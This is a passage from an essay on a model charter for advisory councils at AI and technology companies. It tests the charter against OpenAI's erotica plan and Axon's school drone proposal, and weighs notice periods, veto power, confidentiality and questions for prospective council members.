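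When OpenAI introduced its well-being council, it did not mention advance notice, written replies or published advice. Suppose the charter had been in force on 14 October 2025, and that OpenAI had given the council its plan for erotica that day instead of announcing it. The plan would have required the council's advice, because it meant allowing content that ChatGPT had been trained to avoid.

| Stage | What happened | Under the charter |
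|---|---|---|
| Advice | The council objected in January 2026, three months after Altman's promise | Written advice by 28 October |
| Reply | OpenAI told the members it would go ahead | Signed reasons by 7 November |
| Directors | No report that the objection reached the safety committee | The committee has the advice and reply before the announcement |
| Announcement | Altman promised erotica on 14 October | 13 November at the earliest |
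| Publication | A newspaper revealed the objection in mid-March | The council publishes it with the announcement |

Sam Altman would have had to wait a month before posting on X, but he could still have promised a December launch. Council members would have asked how often the age checks failed. Nobody has published the date of the test in which the checks misclassified 12 per cent of minors, so OpenAI may not have had that figure in October. If it didn't, the members could have asked what error rate the company would accept and held it to that rate.

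Altman could then have rejected the advice and gone ahead. The safety committee might have stopped him, but nothing else in the charter would have. The launch might well have been delayed anyway, since OpenAI was still working on its age checks in December. The clearest difference is that staff, investors and parents would have learned of the council's objection about four months earlier, along with OpenAI's reasons for rejecting it.

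Altman might also have posted without telling the council, just as, according to The Decoder, he posted without warning his own staff. The members could then have said publicly that OpenAI had broken the charter on the day it introduced them as advisers.

### Axon's drones under the charter

Axon followed much of this procedure at first and agreed that the board would publish a full report on the drones. But according to Friedman and colleagues, Axon announced its plan less than three weeks after the vote, before the board had explained its reasons to the company. Under the charter, the board would have given its reasons when it voted.

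Putting the drones in schools was a new use, so Axon would have had to consult the board again. If the employee's e-mail to Friedman on 31 May 2022 had started the 30-day period, the board's advice would have been due by 14 June and Axon's reply by 24 June. Axon could then have announced the plan on 30 June instead of 2 June.

MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, wanted his idea for a Taser drone to be part of the public conversation about school safety. That conversation was most intense just after the Uvalde shooting, so he had a reason not to wait. The charter would have let him take part in it, but not announce a product. It would also have required him to answer the board in writing. Its members wrote in their resignation statement that the drones had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem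 of mass shootings.

Smith could still have announced the drones on 30 June, and following the charter might have made this easier. The members had accepted it before when Axon rejected their advice, and they resigned partly because Axon had bypassed them. If Smith had listened to their objections and rejected them in writing, fewer members might have left, and he would have had less reason to pause the project three days later. A fair procedure can therefore reduce the pressure on a company that intends to go ahead anyway.

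The charter would have made more difference afterwards. For at least a year, Axon could not have let the board disband and replaced it with a council led by one of its own executives. The members who stayed could have chosen successors and kept asking about the drones.

Outsiders used Axon's broken promise against it. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolence, submitted a shareholder proposal to end the drone project and complained that Axon had announced the project without meaningful input from the ethics board. The foundation could make that complaint only because former board members had said publicly what happened.

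### Where the clauses conflict

Engineers speak more freely when they don't expect a council to publish what they say, so the charter keeps discussions private and has the council publish only its advice and the reply. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also withhold the names of people who object to a decision, so that junior employees can object safely, but would name any executive who overrides them. But council members who learn of a danger in a system that the company uses only internally might have to keep it from the public for a year, and would depend on the directors to act in the meantime.

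An independent council may lack inside knowledge, because outsiders take longer to learn how a company works. Employees already know, but they can lose their jobs for objecting. At Axon, worried staff could go to the board's ombudsperson or to an employee outside the normal chain of command. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some council members attend project meetings as liaisons. But a member who attends a team's meetings for three years may start to care about its deadlines. Limiting members to a single term reduces this problem, although they then leave when they understand the company best.

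Giving the council notice before a launch costs little if the company plans for it. A feature that would earn $10 million a year loses about $27,000 for each day of delay, or $820,000 over 30 days. If the product team sends its plan while engineers are still testing, the company loses nothing. A delay could cost much more if a rival is about to launch first. The exception for urgent action covers only steps to stop harm, because otherwise a company could treat every rival's launch as an emergency.

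The hardest choice is whether to give the council a veto. Schuett and colleagues think binding decisions would probably reduce risk more than nonbinding ones. They suggest a compromise in which the company's directors could overrule the ethics board with at least the same proportion of votes. If eight of 12 members voted to block a launch, five of seven directors would have to vote to overrule them. A council with that power would no longer be advisory. Protocol reported that Smith opposed giving Axon's ethics board such rights because companies choose tamer people when they have to give them power. That argument suited him, but it is plausible.

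By contrast, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the ability to warn or recommend is not control. They want an outside supervisor who can halt any action on a short, published list, such as a very large training run. A company can meet both concerns by keeping its critics on a council without a veto and giving a separate body that reads the council's advice the power to stop a launch. The model charter follows this approach, so it works best where the directors are independent. At a company like Meta, whose chief executive can replace the directors, the council would have to rely much more on publication.

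### Why a company might agree

Early criticism can save a company money. Axon's board stressed that design changes are cheap at the start but become too expensive later. A written record can also help executives defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Some respected experts will join a council only if they are free to disagree in public.

A company can adopt a charter before its rivals do without falling far behind them. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company can publish who makes decisions, and how, without revealing anything about what its models can do. They examined fifty older safeguards, including referees and bank supervision, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. A company that won't accept the whole charter could start with notice, written replies and a member's right to explain her resignation. These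 would put little burden on the company, and the right to explain a resignation would give it a reason to keep the other two promises.

A company that mainly wants well-known names on its website will probably resist clauses that allow publication or give members the right to explain a resignation, so candidates can learn a lot from which clauses it tries to remove. Even a company that accepts them all may regret it when a profitable product is at stake. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" for this reason.

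### What to ask before joining

Someone invited to join a council should put these questions to the company:

- Which of last year's decisions would the charter have sent to the council? If there were none, the list is too narrow.
- What has the company already promised the public or its investors? Advice on those subjects may come too late.
- Does the confidentiality agreement let a member explain why she resigned, even if the product is still secret?
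- Who can remove a member, and who decides next year's budget?
- Which directors will read the advice, and have they ever delayed a launch?
- How many decisions changed after earlier advisers objected? Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this more informative than the number of projects a company has stopped.
- May the candidate speak to someone who has left the council?

A new council won't have a record yet, and a company that admits this is more trustworthy than one that describes its process instead. A candidate for the council should also tell the company before she joins what would make her resign. The chief executive will then know when a decision would lead to her resignation, and the candidate will find out whether the company still wants her.
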